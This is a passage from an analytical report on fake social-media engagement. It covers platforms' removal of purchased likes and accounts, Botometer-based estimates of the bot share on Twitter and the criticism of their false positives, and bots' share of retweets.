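The platforms also became more likely to remove the accounts that delivered the engagement. This table shows the share of identified accounts that were gone by the end of the monitoring period.

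| Year | Facebook | X (Twitter) | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4% | 55% | 0% |
| 2022 | 1% | 26% | 0% |
| 2024 | 25% | 50% | 2% |
| 2025 | 39% | 82% | 55% |

These percentages cover only accounts the researchers could see, which on YouTube were the commenters. In 2024 the researchers also could not trace the accounts that shared posts on Facebook.

Closing an account doesn't always remove the fake engagement it produced. VKontakte closed 96% of the identified accounts in 2025, but 70% of their fake engagement remained. X closed 82% of the accounts that could be tested there, but 43% of the fake engagement remained.

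For the early editions, Bay and Fredheim also calculated a half-life, the time for half of the identified accounts to disappear. On Twitter it fell from 68 days in 2019 to 41 in 2020 and 25 in 2021. On Facebook it rose from 124 days to 647 and then fell to 437. The long half-lives are extrapolations from a few weeks in which Facebook removed hardly any accounts, so the difference between 647 and 437 days may mean little.

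### Delivery, reports and advertisements

The centre treats slow delivery as a sign that a platform is resisting. About 60% of the purchased engagement arrived within 24 hours in 2020, 77% in 2021, 89% in 2022 and 93% in 2024. In 2025 delivery slowed for the first time since 2020, and only 76.5% had arrived after 72 hours, compared with about 96% in 2024. Facebook was slower than X and YouTube in 2025.

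In 2024 Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues compared the numbers of likes, comments and shares they had ordered with the numbers that arrived. On every platform they received at least as many likes as they had ordered. On X they received 50% of the comments and 43% of the reposts, while on Facebook they received all the shares.

Platforms have usually removed few of the fake accounts that researchers reported to them. In 2019 the centre reported 100 accounts on each platform. Three weeks later, Facebook had removed 12, Twitter three and YouTube none. For *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*, Fredheim, Bay and colleagues (2023) reported 150 accounts per platform. After five days, Facebook had removed 3% of them, and Twitter and YouTube none. By 2025 Facebook was removing nearly a quarter of the reported accounts within five days, but X removed only 2.5%.

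X's low figure is partly due to timing. The centre reported the accounts five weeks after the purchase. By then X had already closed most of those it was going to find, so the ones left were probably the hardest to recognise. X also seems to catch many accounts eventually. When the 2024 team rechecked the accounts reported in the 2022 study, 11.3% of those on X were still active, compared with 82% to 95% on YouTube and TikTok.

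In 2025 the centre tested advertisements for the first time. It bought accounts already set up for advertising on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, set one up itself on X, and used them to promote posts made with AI. The advertisements cost €130 and brought 206,234 views and 200 likes. Although the advertisers were fake, the platforms showed the advertisements as they would for any customer, so the views were not fake in the sense used here.

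The researchers then spent €121 on fake comments for the advertised posts. After 72 hours, Instagram had received 340% of the number ordered, X 25%, YouTube 21%, Facebook less than 1% and TikTok none. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret the Facebook and TikTok results as strong resistance. However, the sellers may have been unable or unwilling to comment on advertisements there, and the results don't show whether comments were blocked or never attempted.

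### Reading the removal figures

Fake likes can disappear, or fail to appear, for reasons unrelated to the platform. In 2019 Bay and Fredheim found that most sellers were fairly reliable but often delivered more or less than ordered, and that the worst kept the money and delivered nothing. In their case study of verified accounts, they judged that the seller's quality mattered more than the platform in most cases. Sellers can also hide removals. At least one offered a monthly guarantee to "top up" the numbers if a platform reduced them, and Fredheim and colleagues found that sellers increasingly overdelivered at first to make up for later losses.

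The reports don't explain whether each survival rate is a share of what the centre ordered or of what had arrived at the peak. If it is a share of the order, the half of the comments that X refused in 2024 would count as removed, as would any that a seller never sent.

The mix of purchases also makes survival rates hard to compare between years, because fake views tend to stay. In 2019 neither Facebook nor Twitter removed any of the bought views, and YouTube removed about 10%. In 2021 more than 96% of all the fake engagement survived for four weeks, but only 86% did when Bay and Fredheim excluded views. Views made up 96% of the purchase in 2020 and 28% in 2025. If the survival rates give every like and view equal weight, this shift alone would have lowered them.

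In 2019 the centre calculated that the average reduction per post after four weeks was 60% on Twitter, 43% on YouTube and 26% on Facebook. That left 40%, 57% and 74%, close to the 2025 results of 43%, 56% and 79%. The two years are not strictly comparable, because the 2019 calculation gives small orders as much weight as large ones. Still, the improvement since 2020 may be partly a return to 2019 levels.

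The account removals are better evidence of a real change, because views don't identify an account and so can't distort the removal figures. YouTube's removal rate rose from 2% to 55% in a year, far too much for the extra week of monitoring in 2025 to explain. But the centre used six sellers in 2024 and ten in 2025, and a new seller may have a stock of cruder accounts that are easier to catch.

The effective samples are also smaller than the total number of purchased interactions, because a thousand likes from one seller often survive or disappear together and so are closer to one observation than to a thousand. The 2024 experiment covered 44 posts on six platforms, about seven per platform, and on one of the X posts every purchased repost disappeared within four weeks. A single order like that can change a platform's figure by several percentage points.

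Commercial sellers also supply only part of the market. The centre bought from three to 16 of the hundreds of sellers it knows of, and for ethical reasons kept its posts trivial and its orders small. Results could differ for a large political campaign, but it is hard to say in which direction, because a bigger order is easier to notice, while someone who wants to influence an election may pay for better accounts.

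The survival rate of bought engagement doesn't show how much of a platform's engagement is fake. The finding that 43% of the bought engagement remained on X doesn't mean that 43% of X's engagement is fake, or even that X has less fake engagement than Facebook. If sellers sent 10 million fake likes to one platform, which removed 90%, and 100,000 to another of the same size, which removed 10%, the first would be left with 1 million fake likes and the second with 90,000.

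The 2025 edition contains some errors of its own:

- *TikTok's survival rate.* It is 83.13% in the text and 68.13% in the table.
- *The €252.* In one place this sum pays for the ordinary likes, comments, shares and views, and in another it pays for the advertising test, whose separate costs come to €251. The money can't have covered both, so the cost of a fake like that year can't be worked out. The comment totals for the two parts are also almost the same, 17,553 and 17,442, which suggests that some comments may have been counted twice.
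- *X's account removals.* The summary puts them at about half, while the main text gives 82%.
- *Earlier averages.* The 2025 edition puts the average share of accounts removed at about 20% in 2021, 14% in 2022 and 13% in 2024. The original editions had 25%, 16% and 15%, so the improvement looks slightly larger than it was.

None of these changes the order of Facebook, X and YouTube, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between years.

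### What else the accounts promoted

The accounts that deliver a test purchase also serve other customers, and the researchers can track some of that activity. In every edition, most of it promotes commercial clients such as online influencers, shops and cryptocurrency projects, some of them scams. In 2019 the political beneficiaries included the official accounts of two presidents and a European political party, though most such beneficiaries were outside the West. About four in five of the Facebook accounts had engaged with at least some political content.

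In 2022 the researchers followed more than 4,500 accounts. The Facebook accounts had boosted five government ministries in Azerbaijan, and the Twitter accounts had boosted two Colombian presidential candidates and a candidate for the leadership of Britain's Conservative Party. In 2024 the accounts on X had engaged with about 17 political topics. Most of the American content they amplified was hostile to the Democratic Party, but some accounts also posted favourable comments about Kamala Harris, its presidential candidate. The team found only one political topic on Facebook that year and none on YouTube.

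In 2025 the political material shifted towards China's armed forces. Hundreds of the Facebook accounts followed pages that presented themselves as Chinese news sources and showed missile launches and new warships. Facebook labelled one of these pages as Chinese state-controlled media. Accounts on X and YouTube also promoted Chinese military strength.

The data don't show who paid for the engagement these politicians and governments received. A supporter or an opponent could have ordered it. Some of it may not have been ordered at all, since sellers use their accounts on other people's posts and Pages to make the accounts look ordinary. Fredheim and colleagues therefore describe the extra attention as "possibly unwelcome".

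### How the platforms answered

The companies mainly object that the experiments are too small to matter. They told the centre in 2021 that they prioritise content likely to have a large effect or cause harm, and that small purchases fall below their thresholds. Twitter added that it had since removed 90% of the accounts that had interacted with the centre's posts, and that the posts had received little or no genuine engagement. The centre's figure of 55% is compatible with this because it covers only the first four weeks.

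Bay and Fredheim answered that anyone who wants to avoid detection can spread a large campaign over more time, accounts and posts, so that each part is small. The 2024 team agreed that its experiment had probably escaped notice because it was small, and considered this the weakness worth reporting. Ignoring 100 fake likes on a dull post does no obvious harm, but a platform that can't detect them there may also miss them in a campaign made up of thousands of such orders.

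The companies have become less willing to discuss the results. In 2021 Twitter, TikTok, Meta and Google all met the researchers. In 2022 only TikTok and YouTube replied. In 2024 Meta and TikTok discussed the findings, Google asked for more information without commenting on them, and X didn't answer. In 2025 only TikTok responded. It removed the fake engagement from the sample of posts the researchers showed it, but left similar engagement on the other posts.

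## Estimating the bot share of accounts

Test purchases show what sellers deliver, but not how many of a platform's accounts are fake. Outside researchers usually estimate that share with a classifier. They have worked almost entirely on Twitter, and mostly with Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University released in 2014 as BotOrNot. Its estimates range from under 1% to more than half of the accounts examined. Much of that variation comes from the program's errors, the score above which an account is counted as a bot, and the choice of accounts.

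### How Botometer scores an account

1. *Labelled accounts.* The developers start with accounts that somebody has already labelled as bots or humans. The first collection had about 15,000 bots, which earlier researchers had caught with decoy accounts, and 16,000 humans.
2. *Features.* The program downloads up to 200 of an account's latest tweets and up to 100 tweets that mention it. It converts these and the profile into more than 1,000 numbers, such as the account's age, the digits in its name, the time between its tweets and how often it uses verbs.
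3. *Score.* A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, processes these numbers. Each tree puts the account through a series of yes-or-no tests and votes "bot" or "human". The score is the fraction of trees that vote "bot".
4. *Threshold.* The researcher chooses a score above which an account counts as a bot, often 0.5.
5. *Count.* The estimate is the number of accounts above the threshold divided by the number scored.

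A Botometer score of 0.7 means that 70% of the model's decision trees classified the account as a bot, not that the account has a 70% chance of being one. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter by Botometer's developers, reports that users commonly made this mistake, so later versions of the website showed a scale from 0 to 5. The third version added a "complete automation probability", which adjusts for bots being a minority by assuming that they make up 15% of all accounts. The fourth used separate models for different types of bot. A lighter program, BotometerLite, uses only the profile data that comes with every tweet and can score about 200 times as many accounts in a day.

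Developers usually report accuracy as the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program has an AUC of 1. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic, reports an AUC of 0.99 for the fourth version and counts accounts that score above 0.5 as bots, a common threshold. The estimated bot share depends heavily on how many humans score above that threshold, which the AUC does not show.

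### The main estimates

The most quoted estimate, that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots, comes from Varol, Ferrara and colleagues' *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017). They monitored about a tenth of all public tweets for three months from October 2015 and kept the approximately 14 million accounts that had an English-language profile, at least 200 tweets in all and at least 90 in those months.

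The decoy accounts had caught their bots years earlier, so the team also had four volunteers label 3,000 newer accounts, 300 from each tenth of the score range. The volunteers saw examples first but had no fixed rules, and they spent about 35 seconds on each account. Pairs of volunteers agreed 75% of the time, which is only moderately better than chance. The researchers then chose the threshold at which the program matched the labels most often. The estimated bot share was 9% with a model trained only on the older bots and up to 15% with one trained only on the new labels. This range shows how the estimate changes with the examples of bots used in training, and is not a margin of error.

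Varol and colleagues also sorted the accounts into groups, three of which contained mostly bots: self-promoters such as recruiters, spammers with few followers, and accounts that posted automatically from services such as YouTube and Instagram. Some in the last group may have belonged to people who had stopped using Twitter. The 9% to 15% estimate therefore includes many accounts that no one would pay to like or retweet a post.

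Later writers often omit which accounts the estimate covers. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review article, gives the figure as the share of "Twitter users" who are bots, although the sample excluded accounts that tweeted less than about once a day or used a language other than English.

For *Just Another Day on Twitter* (Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues, 2023), 80 researchers collected all 375 million tweets, in every language, sent in the 24 hours from the afternoon of 20 September 2022, about a month before Elon Musk bought the company. The tweets came from 40.2 million accounts, and nearly 20% of these scored above 0.5 on BotometerLite. The share was much higher among newer accounts. Bots may have become more common, or Twitter may already have removed the older ones. BotometerLite, which relies on profile data, may also have misclassified some new users as bots because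 their profiles were sparse.

Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, surveyed earlier studies and concluded that between 9% and 21% of accounts engage in some kind of spam, averaging about 12.5%, plus or minus two points. He applied these figures to all Twitter accounts, but the studies covered narrower groups. The estimates were 21.1% for accounts that discussed the 2018 US midterm elections, 18% for accounts that took part in a 2017 campaign against the French presidential candidate Emmanuel Macron, and 14.4% for accounts that discussed the 2016 US election. The fourth was the 2017 estimate for active English-language accounts. A simple average of the four would be about 16%. Operators who want to influence an election send their bots to election discussions, so the figures probably overstate the share on the whole platform.

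### Estimates made during Musk's purchase

In May 2022, during Musk's dispute with Twitter over its estimate that under 5% of accounts were fake, the Israeli company Cyabra announced that it had found 13.7%, The Times of Israel reported in *Fake accounts on Twitter comprise over 13%, says Israeli tech startup*. Cyabra had used public data, and Musk's team then hired it to repeat the analysis on the "firehose", the stream of data that Twitter had given him.

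Twitter's lawyers obtained documents from Musk's analysts and used them against him. Reuters' *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims of fake accounts* (2022) reported that two of his data scientists had estimated the share of fake accounts at 5.3% and 11% in early July, shortly before he told Twitter that it was "wildly higher" than 5%. KVIA, an American television station, reported that a firm other than Cyabra produced the 5.3% estimate and stated it with 90% confidence, so the 11% was probably Cyabra's second result.

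CBS News' *As Twitter's new owner, Musk gets his chance to defeat bots* describes a third analysis, in which the firm CounterAction estimated that 10% to 14.2% of monetizable accounts were spam, depending on the measure. CounterAction expected that data Twitter had withheld would show a higher rate. The firm worked with Ferrara, Musk's expert witness, whose own analysis of about 350 pages remained in confidential court filings. Filippo Menczer, a Botometer developer who advised Twitter, guessed that the problem was smaller than Musk said and larger than Twitter claimed, but added that nobody knew exactly.

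Musk's countersuit also used Botometer, through its public website. Silicon UK's *Expert Questions Musk Twitter Bot Figures Amidst Legal Battle* reports that his lawyers counted 33% of "visible accounts" as false or spam, and used this to derive a minimum of 10% for Twitter overall. Kai-Cheng Yang, who maintained Botometer, said the figure "doesn't mean anything". ETV Bharat quotes him explaining that the result depends on the cutoff score for counting an account as a bot, for example three or two.

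| Estimate | Population | Method | Bot or spam share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varol and colleagues | 14 million active English-language accounts, 2015–16 | Botometer, most accurate threshold | 9–15% |
| Pfeffer and colleagues | 40 million accounts that tweeted on one day in 2022 | BotometerLite, above 0.5 | nearly 20% |
| Cyabra, May 2022 | accounts in public data | its own program | 13.7% |
| Musk's other firm, July 2022 | Twitter's user base | not public | 5.3% |
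| CounterAction, July 2022 | monetizable accounts | firehose data | 10–14.2% |
| Musk's countersuit, August 2022 | "visible accounts" | Botometer | 33% |

Teslarati's *Over 80% of Twitter accounts are likely bots* reported the view of a former FBI security specialist. If that share applied to daily users, fewer than 46 million of the 229 million that Twitter reported in early 2022 were people. Even the analysts whom Musk paid estimated a much lower share of bots.

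### What errors do to a count

The Botometer results in the table are raw counts, which include every human the program mistakes for a bot and leave out every bot it misses. Suppose that the true share of bots is *p*. The program flags a proportion *s* of the bots (the hit rate) and a proportion *f* of the humans (the false positive rate). The flagged share *q* is then

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

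Solving for the true share gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In a sample of 1,000 accounts that includes 50 bots, *p* is 5%. A program with a hit rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% flags 40 of the bots and 95 of the 950 humans. It therefore estimates the bot share at 13.5%, and about 70% of the 135 accounts it flags are human. The false positives outnumber the correct flags because the sample has so many more humans than bots.

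A researcher who knew both error rates could work back from 13.5% to 5%. But a small mistake in the false positive rate makes the corrected figure unreliable, as the table shows for the same 13.5% and 80% hit rate.

| False positive rate | True share of bots |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11.3% |
| 8% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 5.0% |
| 12% | 2.2% |
| 13.5% | 0% |

As with Twitter's own reviews, a larger sample does not correct such errors.

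Varol and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 15% and a hit rate of 89% against labels assigned by volunteers. At those rates, at least 15% of accounts would be flagged even on a platform with no bots, so a flagged share of 9% would be impossible. The error rates must therefore have been lower among the 14 million accounts than in the labelled set. This is plausible because the labelled set drew equally from every part of the score range and so included many more borderline cases than Twitter as a whole. The researchers also tested their first model with each part of the range weighted by its real size. It disagreed with the volunteers on 14% of accounts, about as many as the researchers estimated were bots. The disagreements run in both directions and may partly cancel out, by an unknown amount.

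Error rates also vary with the kind of account. Ferrara reproduces two independent tests. Echeverría and colleagues (2018) found that the second version of Botometer gave scores above 0.5 to 97% of one set of fake followers but to fewer than 3% of the accounts in a large network of "bursty" bots. Alipur and colleagues (2022) tested a later version on accounts bought from vendors and caught 80% of them. On the TwiBot-20 dataset, it caught 30% of the bots and wrongly flagged 22% of the humans. For accounts like those, the flagged share would rise only from 22% if none were bots to 30% if all were.

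These tests make the 20% found by Pfeffer and colleagues hard to interpret. If BotometerLite caught 80% of bots and wrongly flagged 6% of humans, the true share was about 19%. If it caught 80% of bots but wrongly flagged 15% of humans, the true share was under 8%. If it wrongly flagged 6% of humans but caught only 30% of bots, the true share was about 58%.

Ferrara draws a more favourable conclusion from the same tests. He considers Botometer the best public tool and rates its accuracy as moderate to very high, above 80% on almost all data. He argues that the estimates are reliable because studies broadly agree. But most of the studies used similar classifiers with similar training data, so they could agree because they share the same errors. A classifier that is 80% accurate can also report several times too many bots if bots are rare.

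### The dispute over false positives

The sharpest criticism comes from Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. They argue that counting accounts above a threshold is circular. The best rule for sorting accounts with features *x* is to label one a bot when

*p*(Bot) · *p*(*x* | Bot) > (1 − *p*(Bot)) · *p*(*x* | Human).

The rule requires *p*(Bot), the share of bots in the population, which is what the researcher is trying to estimate. Moving the threshold has the same effect as assuming a different share, so researchers can get the result they expect by choosing a lower threshold to find more bots or a higher one to find fewer. A threshold of 0.5 isn't neutral either, because it assumes that the population has roughly the same proportion of bots as Botometer's training data. The complete automation probability assumes a share of 15%,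 which was Varol and colleagues' own estimate.

The argument holds for raw counts but not for counts corrected for the classifier's error rates. In the example above, a loose threshold that catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of human accounts flagged 13.5% of all accounts. A strict threshold that catches 40% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of human accounts would flag about 3%. The formula gives 5% in both cases. The correction works only if the researcher has measured the error rates on accounts from the population under study, and few studies did this.

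Gallwitz and Kreil tested Botometer on accounts that clearly belonged to real people. In April 2018, it scored 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter above 0.5. By May 2019 the figure had fallen to 0.4%, and they suspect that the developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. That month, Botometer still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It also failed to flag 60.7% of the self-declared bots in the Botwiki directory.

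In May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil also repeated a study by Keller and Klinger (2019), which had found that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of seven German parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. They used Botometer to score 521,991 followers who had tweeted at least once. With the same strict threshold of 0.76, they classified 51.8% as bots; a threshold of 0.5 would have given 67%. The number of bots had surely not grown fivefold while the total number of followers fell. Botometer's developers had released a new version in the meantime, which probably explains much of the difference.

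The two researchers examined by hand every 2,500th account on a ranked list of the 270,572 flagged accounts, 109 in all, looking at the content and timing of their tweets and the apps they had used. They judged that none was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and many others had been inactive for months or years. The local branch of a political party had scored as a bot, perhaps because it often cross-posted from Facebook and Instagram.

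Gallwitz and Kreil's second check used a study of vaccine tweets by Dunn and colleagues (2020), the only team that had shared its list of bots. Botometer had flagged 197,971 of 5.1 million accounts, or 3.8%. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 132 of the flagged accounts and could examine 121. They classified 116 as people or organisations with no sign of automation, among them a paediatrician in California and a public health officer in Kampala. The other five used some automation, such as a feed of job offers, and none was spreading criticism of vaccines. Two other studies had similar results. In a 2021 study, He and colleagues found no bots among 500 accounts that had tweeted about masks, while Botometer flagged 29. Poddar and colleagues (2021) checked 68 flagged accounts and found one that was automated.

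Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that such studies have measured only false positives, and that they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. The hand checks are strong evidence for the first claim and weaker evidence for the second. Even if a check of 109 flagged accounts finds no bots, up to about 3% of all flagged accounts could be bots by ordinary statistical standards. That would be about 7,000 accounts, or 1.4% of the German parties' followers. In the vaccine sample, 11 of the 132 accounts had disappeared, and accounts that Twitter removes are more likely than others to be bots. If all 11 were bots, the automated share would rise from 4% to 12%, still a small minority.

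Manual checks can miss fake accounts. The 862 retweet bots that Elmas and colleagues studied were probably real people's hijacked accounts, so a reviewer who searched for the owner might well have found one. Reviewers also look for signs of automation in an account's posts, but Ferrara notes that fake accounts are often nearly inactive and mainly follow other users or like their posts. To an outsider, such an account can look exactly like one whose owner gave up after a single tweet. Gallwitz and Kreil define a social bot as an automated account that poses as human to manipulate public opinion. This definition excludes many accounts that sell retweets to shops and influencers, though they are central to fake engagement.

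Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020, *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*) measured how often bot detection mistakes humans for bots and bots for humans. They collected daily bot-detection scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. The accounts included 1,018 members of the US Congress and the German parliament and 955 bots, most of them openly declared as bots. Varol and colleagues had labelled the other 2,161 accounts, 1,462 as humans and 699 as bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the data so that 15% of the accounts were bots.

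With the threshold at 0.76, 59% of the accounts Botometer flagged were bots, and it missed about 80% of the bots. In a sample that combined German politicians with a set of bots, 24% of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed about 90% of the bots. By the formula above, the first result implies a hit rate of 20% and a false positive rate of roughly 2.5%, so Botometer would have reported about 5% bots in a population that had 15%. A strict threshold can make a count too low even when many of the flagged accounts are people.

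The scores were also unstable. About 27% of the self-declared bots crossed the 0.76 threshold at least once in the three months, as did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. Two studies that collect scores a week apart may therefore classify some accounts differently.

The developers objected that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found one who had, by linking her Facebook account to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted. This answers the objection for these politicians. But politicians and novelty bots are unusual accounts, so error rates measured on them may not hold for ordinary users or bots designed to avoid detection.

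Yang and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They acknowledge that accuracy falls on languages and account types missing from the training data, and recommend that researchers label a batch of accounts from their own sample and train a classifier on it. Where this isn't possible, they suggest comparing the whole distribution of scores between two groups, or repeating the analysis with several thresholds, instead of dividing accounts at one arbitrary threshold. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser reject comparing distributions as a way to measure how common bots are, because their own samples had different distributions even when each contained 15% bots.

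Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agree that the program's fourth version performed better overall. But the developers had trained it on the politician and bot accounts that critics had used to test the program, so good results on those accounts no longer show how well it works on others. Alipur and colleagues found in 2022 that it caught 99% of the Botwiki bots, most of which it had missed in 2019, but by then those bots were also in the training data.

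The best evidence on the developers' side is another hand check, by Chang and Ferrara (2022). Three researchers reviewed 200 accounts from a study of the Covid-19 debate and agreed with Botometer on 88% of them on average, according to the text of Ferrara's survey, though the survey's summary table gives 76%. Either number is far from the near-total failure that Gallwitz and Kreil found. If half the accounts in the sample had been flagged as bots, as seems likely, even 76% agreement means that the reviewers accepted at least half of the flagged accounts as bots. The samples differ, and the differences between reviewers may be larger still. Varol's volunteers disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time, and Gallwitz and Kreil point out that people who expect many bots are likely to see them. Hand labels also contain errors, and outside reviewers have no list of accounts with known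 owners to check them against.

Botometer's raw counts are therefore poor estimates of the bot share, and the critics' checks suggest that they are often much too high for ordinary discussions. The program recognises some types of bought account well but misses others almost completely.

### Which accounts get into the sample

Even a perfect classifier would give different bot shares for different samples. Researchers on Twitter mostly found accounts through their tweets, so their samples missed accounts that only liked, followed or read. Pfeffer and colleagues point out that this leaves out accounts that only inflate follower counts. That omission lowers the estimated bot share, but the samples also leave out the many people who read without posting, which raises it.

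The estimated bot share also depends on how long accounts are observed. Suppose that 5% of the accounts that tweet in a month are bots that post every day, and that the humans post on one day in five. On any given day, all of the bots tweet but only a fifth of the humans do, so the bot share is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.19), or 21%, although 5% is also correct for the month. This could explain some of the gap between the share for one day in 2022 and Twitter's own estimate, although Twitter also counted daily users who never posted.

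Samples of accounts discussing one topic have a similar bias, because bots are more active on some topics than others. GZERO's *Musk promised to rid X of bots, but they love his tweets* reports a Cyabra analysis in which about 20% of the accounts that interacted with five of Musk's election posts were bots. This figure can't be used as an estimate for X as a whole.

Account removals, by contrast, lower the estimated bot share, because researchers who score accounts weeks after collecting their tweets cannot score those Twitter has since removed. In the study of the 2018 midterms covered in Ferrara's survey, Botometer returned no score for 35,029 accounts, 3.5% of the total. Twitter had suspended 99.4% of those accounts.

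Onur Varol, the lead author of the 2017 estimate, examined in a 2022 paper why such estimates disagree. Pfeffer and colleagues, who include Varol, summarise his explanation that researchers use different definitions, datasets and models, and that each source of data (live tweets, follower networks or old archives) captures a different set of accounts. They think only someone with access to Twitter's internal database could make a fair assessment.

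Definitions of a fake account can differ widely. In a May 2022 audit, the marketing software company SparkToro counted an account as fake if no human regularly wrote its tweets, read its timeline or otherwise took part, according to The Express Tribune. That definition includes harmless bots that collect news. Twitter's reviewers looked for accounts that broke its spam rules, which could include accounts run by people. Even with a single definition, detection tools differ. *Insights into elections* applied three of them to one set of tweets about the 2018 midterms. Two gave scores on different scales and needed separate thresholds, and the third provided only a list of bots it had already found.

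During the dispute between Musk and Twitter, Yang and Menczer wrote in Nieman Lab (2022) that estimating the percentage of Twitter accounts that are bots had become very difficult, and that arguing over an estimate's accuracy might miss the point.

### After free access to Twitter's data ended

Botometer needed fresh data from Twitter to score an account, so it stopped working when the company restricted access. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed the program's records from September 2020 to June 2023, which contain about 251 million queries on 99 million accounts. Checks by ordinary users fell from around 520 a day in June 2023 to none by early July. The program returned in September 2024 as Botometer X, which provides only past scores.

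The 99 million scored accounts cannot replace a random sample, because users chose which accounts to submit, and bulk users such as researchers sent 97.5% of the queries. Even among the accounts that ordinary people looked up one by one, 62% tweeted mainly in English, compared with 34% on Twitter generally. The records do offer some support for the public's suspicions. Elmas found 801 accounts that at least five different people had checked on the same day. By August 2026, the platform had suspended 22% of these, compared with an estimated 13% of checked accounts in general. However, the suspensions may have been unrelated to automation, and most of the 801 accounts were not suspended.

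Researchers can still use the old scores for particular groups. Shafin and Carbunar (2025), in *Duplicating Deceit*, looked up 5,493 accounts that had posted copies of false claims identified by an Indian fact-checking organisation. They counted an account as a bot only if its raw score and its complete automation probability both exceeded 0.9. Only 44 accounts (0.8%) did, and they concluded that real users ran most of the others. The strict threshold limits false positives but must miss many bots, so the 0.8% is better read as a minimum. If the threshold caught one bot in 20, the true share would be about 16%. Many of the accounts also tweeted in Hindi, a language for which Botometer's accuracy is uncertain.

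A new estimate for X would probably need a modest random sample rather than millions of accounts. With 1,000 accounts and a true bot share near 5%, the sampling error would be about 1.4 percentage points. Several trained reviewers could label the accounts, report how often they disagreed, and test their accuracy on purchased accounts of known origin. X's data charges would be affordable for a sample that small. The harder problems are drawing a random sample when X publishes no list of active accounts, and judging accounts that never post.

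### Why Facebook and YouTube have almost no such estimates

Estimating the bot share with a tool like Botometer requires a broad sample of accounts and each account's public history. For years, Twitter supplied both through a stream of public tweets and an interface that returned any public account's recent posts. Facebook does not share data on individual accounts with researchers, and Yang and colleagues say this makes bots there very hard to study. Researchers can score accounts that react to a chosen Page, or buy likes and inspect the accounts that deliver them, but neither group is a representative sample of Facebook's users.

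On YouTube, outside researchers can collect only the accounts that write comments, which are a self-selected group. A short comment also gives a classifier far less data than 200 tweets. Bots can watch videos without signing in, so even an exact share of fake accounts would be little help in estimating how many views are fake.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to data, which could eventually change this. In early 2024, Yang and colleagues were unsure whether researchers would get the data they needed. The EU later fined X, partly for obstructing such access.

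## Bots among shares and retweets

Researchers have also estimated what fraction of shares come from bots, almost always on Twitter and usually with Botometer, whose errors carry over to the results. Their estimates range from about 15% to two thirds. It is harder to determine whether this activity brings posts to more people.

### How much of the sharing bots do

*Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (Bessi and Ferrara, 2016) is based on 20.7 million tweets from 2.8 million accounts, collected over five weeks before the election using 23 hashtags and keywords. Twitter's limits on data requests kept Bessi and Ferrara from scoring every account for bot likelihood, so they scored the 50,000 most active, which had posted about 60% of the tweets. The 7,183 accounts that scored above 0.5 had posted 2.3 million tweets. They extrapolated from this that about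 400,000 bots (15% of the accounts) had posted 3.8 million tweets (19%).

The extrapolation assumes that bots were about as common among accounts that tweeted once or twice as among the most active accounts. The 7,183 accounts that scored as bots posted 11% of all the tweets, and the rest of the 19% is extrapolated.

In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) collected every public tweet from May 2016 to March 2017 that linked to articles from 120 websites known for publishing false or misleading stories. The 13.6 million tweets linked to 389,569 articles. In a random sample of 915 accounts that had posted these links, 6% scored as bots, and they had posted 31% of the tweets. This implies that the average bot posted about seven times as much as the average human. But the sample included only about 55 bots, so a few very active ones could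 have changed the result considerably. Among the 961 accounts that posted the most links, 33% scored as bots.

*Bots in the Twittersphere* (Pew Research Center, 2018) gives the highest estimate, that bots posted 66% of tweeted links to popular websites. The study covered 1.2 million links to 2,315 sites, tweeted by English-language users in the summer of 2017. Bots' estimated share was 90% for links to adult sites and 57% for links to news sites that covered politics. The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22% of the links to news sites, compared with 6% for the 500 most active humans.

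Pew did not try to separate harmless bots, such as automatic news feeds, from deceptive ones, or to measure how many people saw the links. Its 66% therefore measures how much link posting was automated, not what share of retweets were bought.

Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024), in *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, also estimated that a high share of accounts were bots. They studied 201,010 tweets about the activist group Extinction Rebellion during climate protests in late 2019, and counted an account as a bot only if Botometer and at least one of their own classifiers agreed. They classified 48% of 93,499 accounts as bots, which would be 36% of all 122,130 accounts in their data if the rest were human. The accounts classified as bots made 51% of the retweets, mostly of tweets by other bots.

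| Study | What the researchers counted | Share from bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bessi and Ferrara | tweets about the US election, autumn 2016 | 19% |
| Shao and colleagues | tweets linking to low-credibility articles, 2016–17 | 31% |
| Pew Research Center | tweeted links to popular websites, summer 2017 | 66% |
| Li and colleagues | retweets about Extinction Rebellion, late 2019 | 51% |
| *Unraveling the Use of Disinformation Hashtags by Social Bots*, a study of the pandemic | posts on disputed Covid-19 topics, March–July 2020 | 14.8% |

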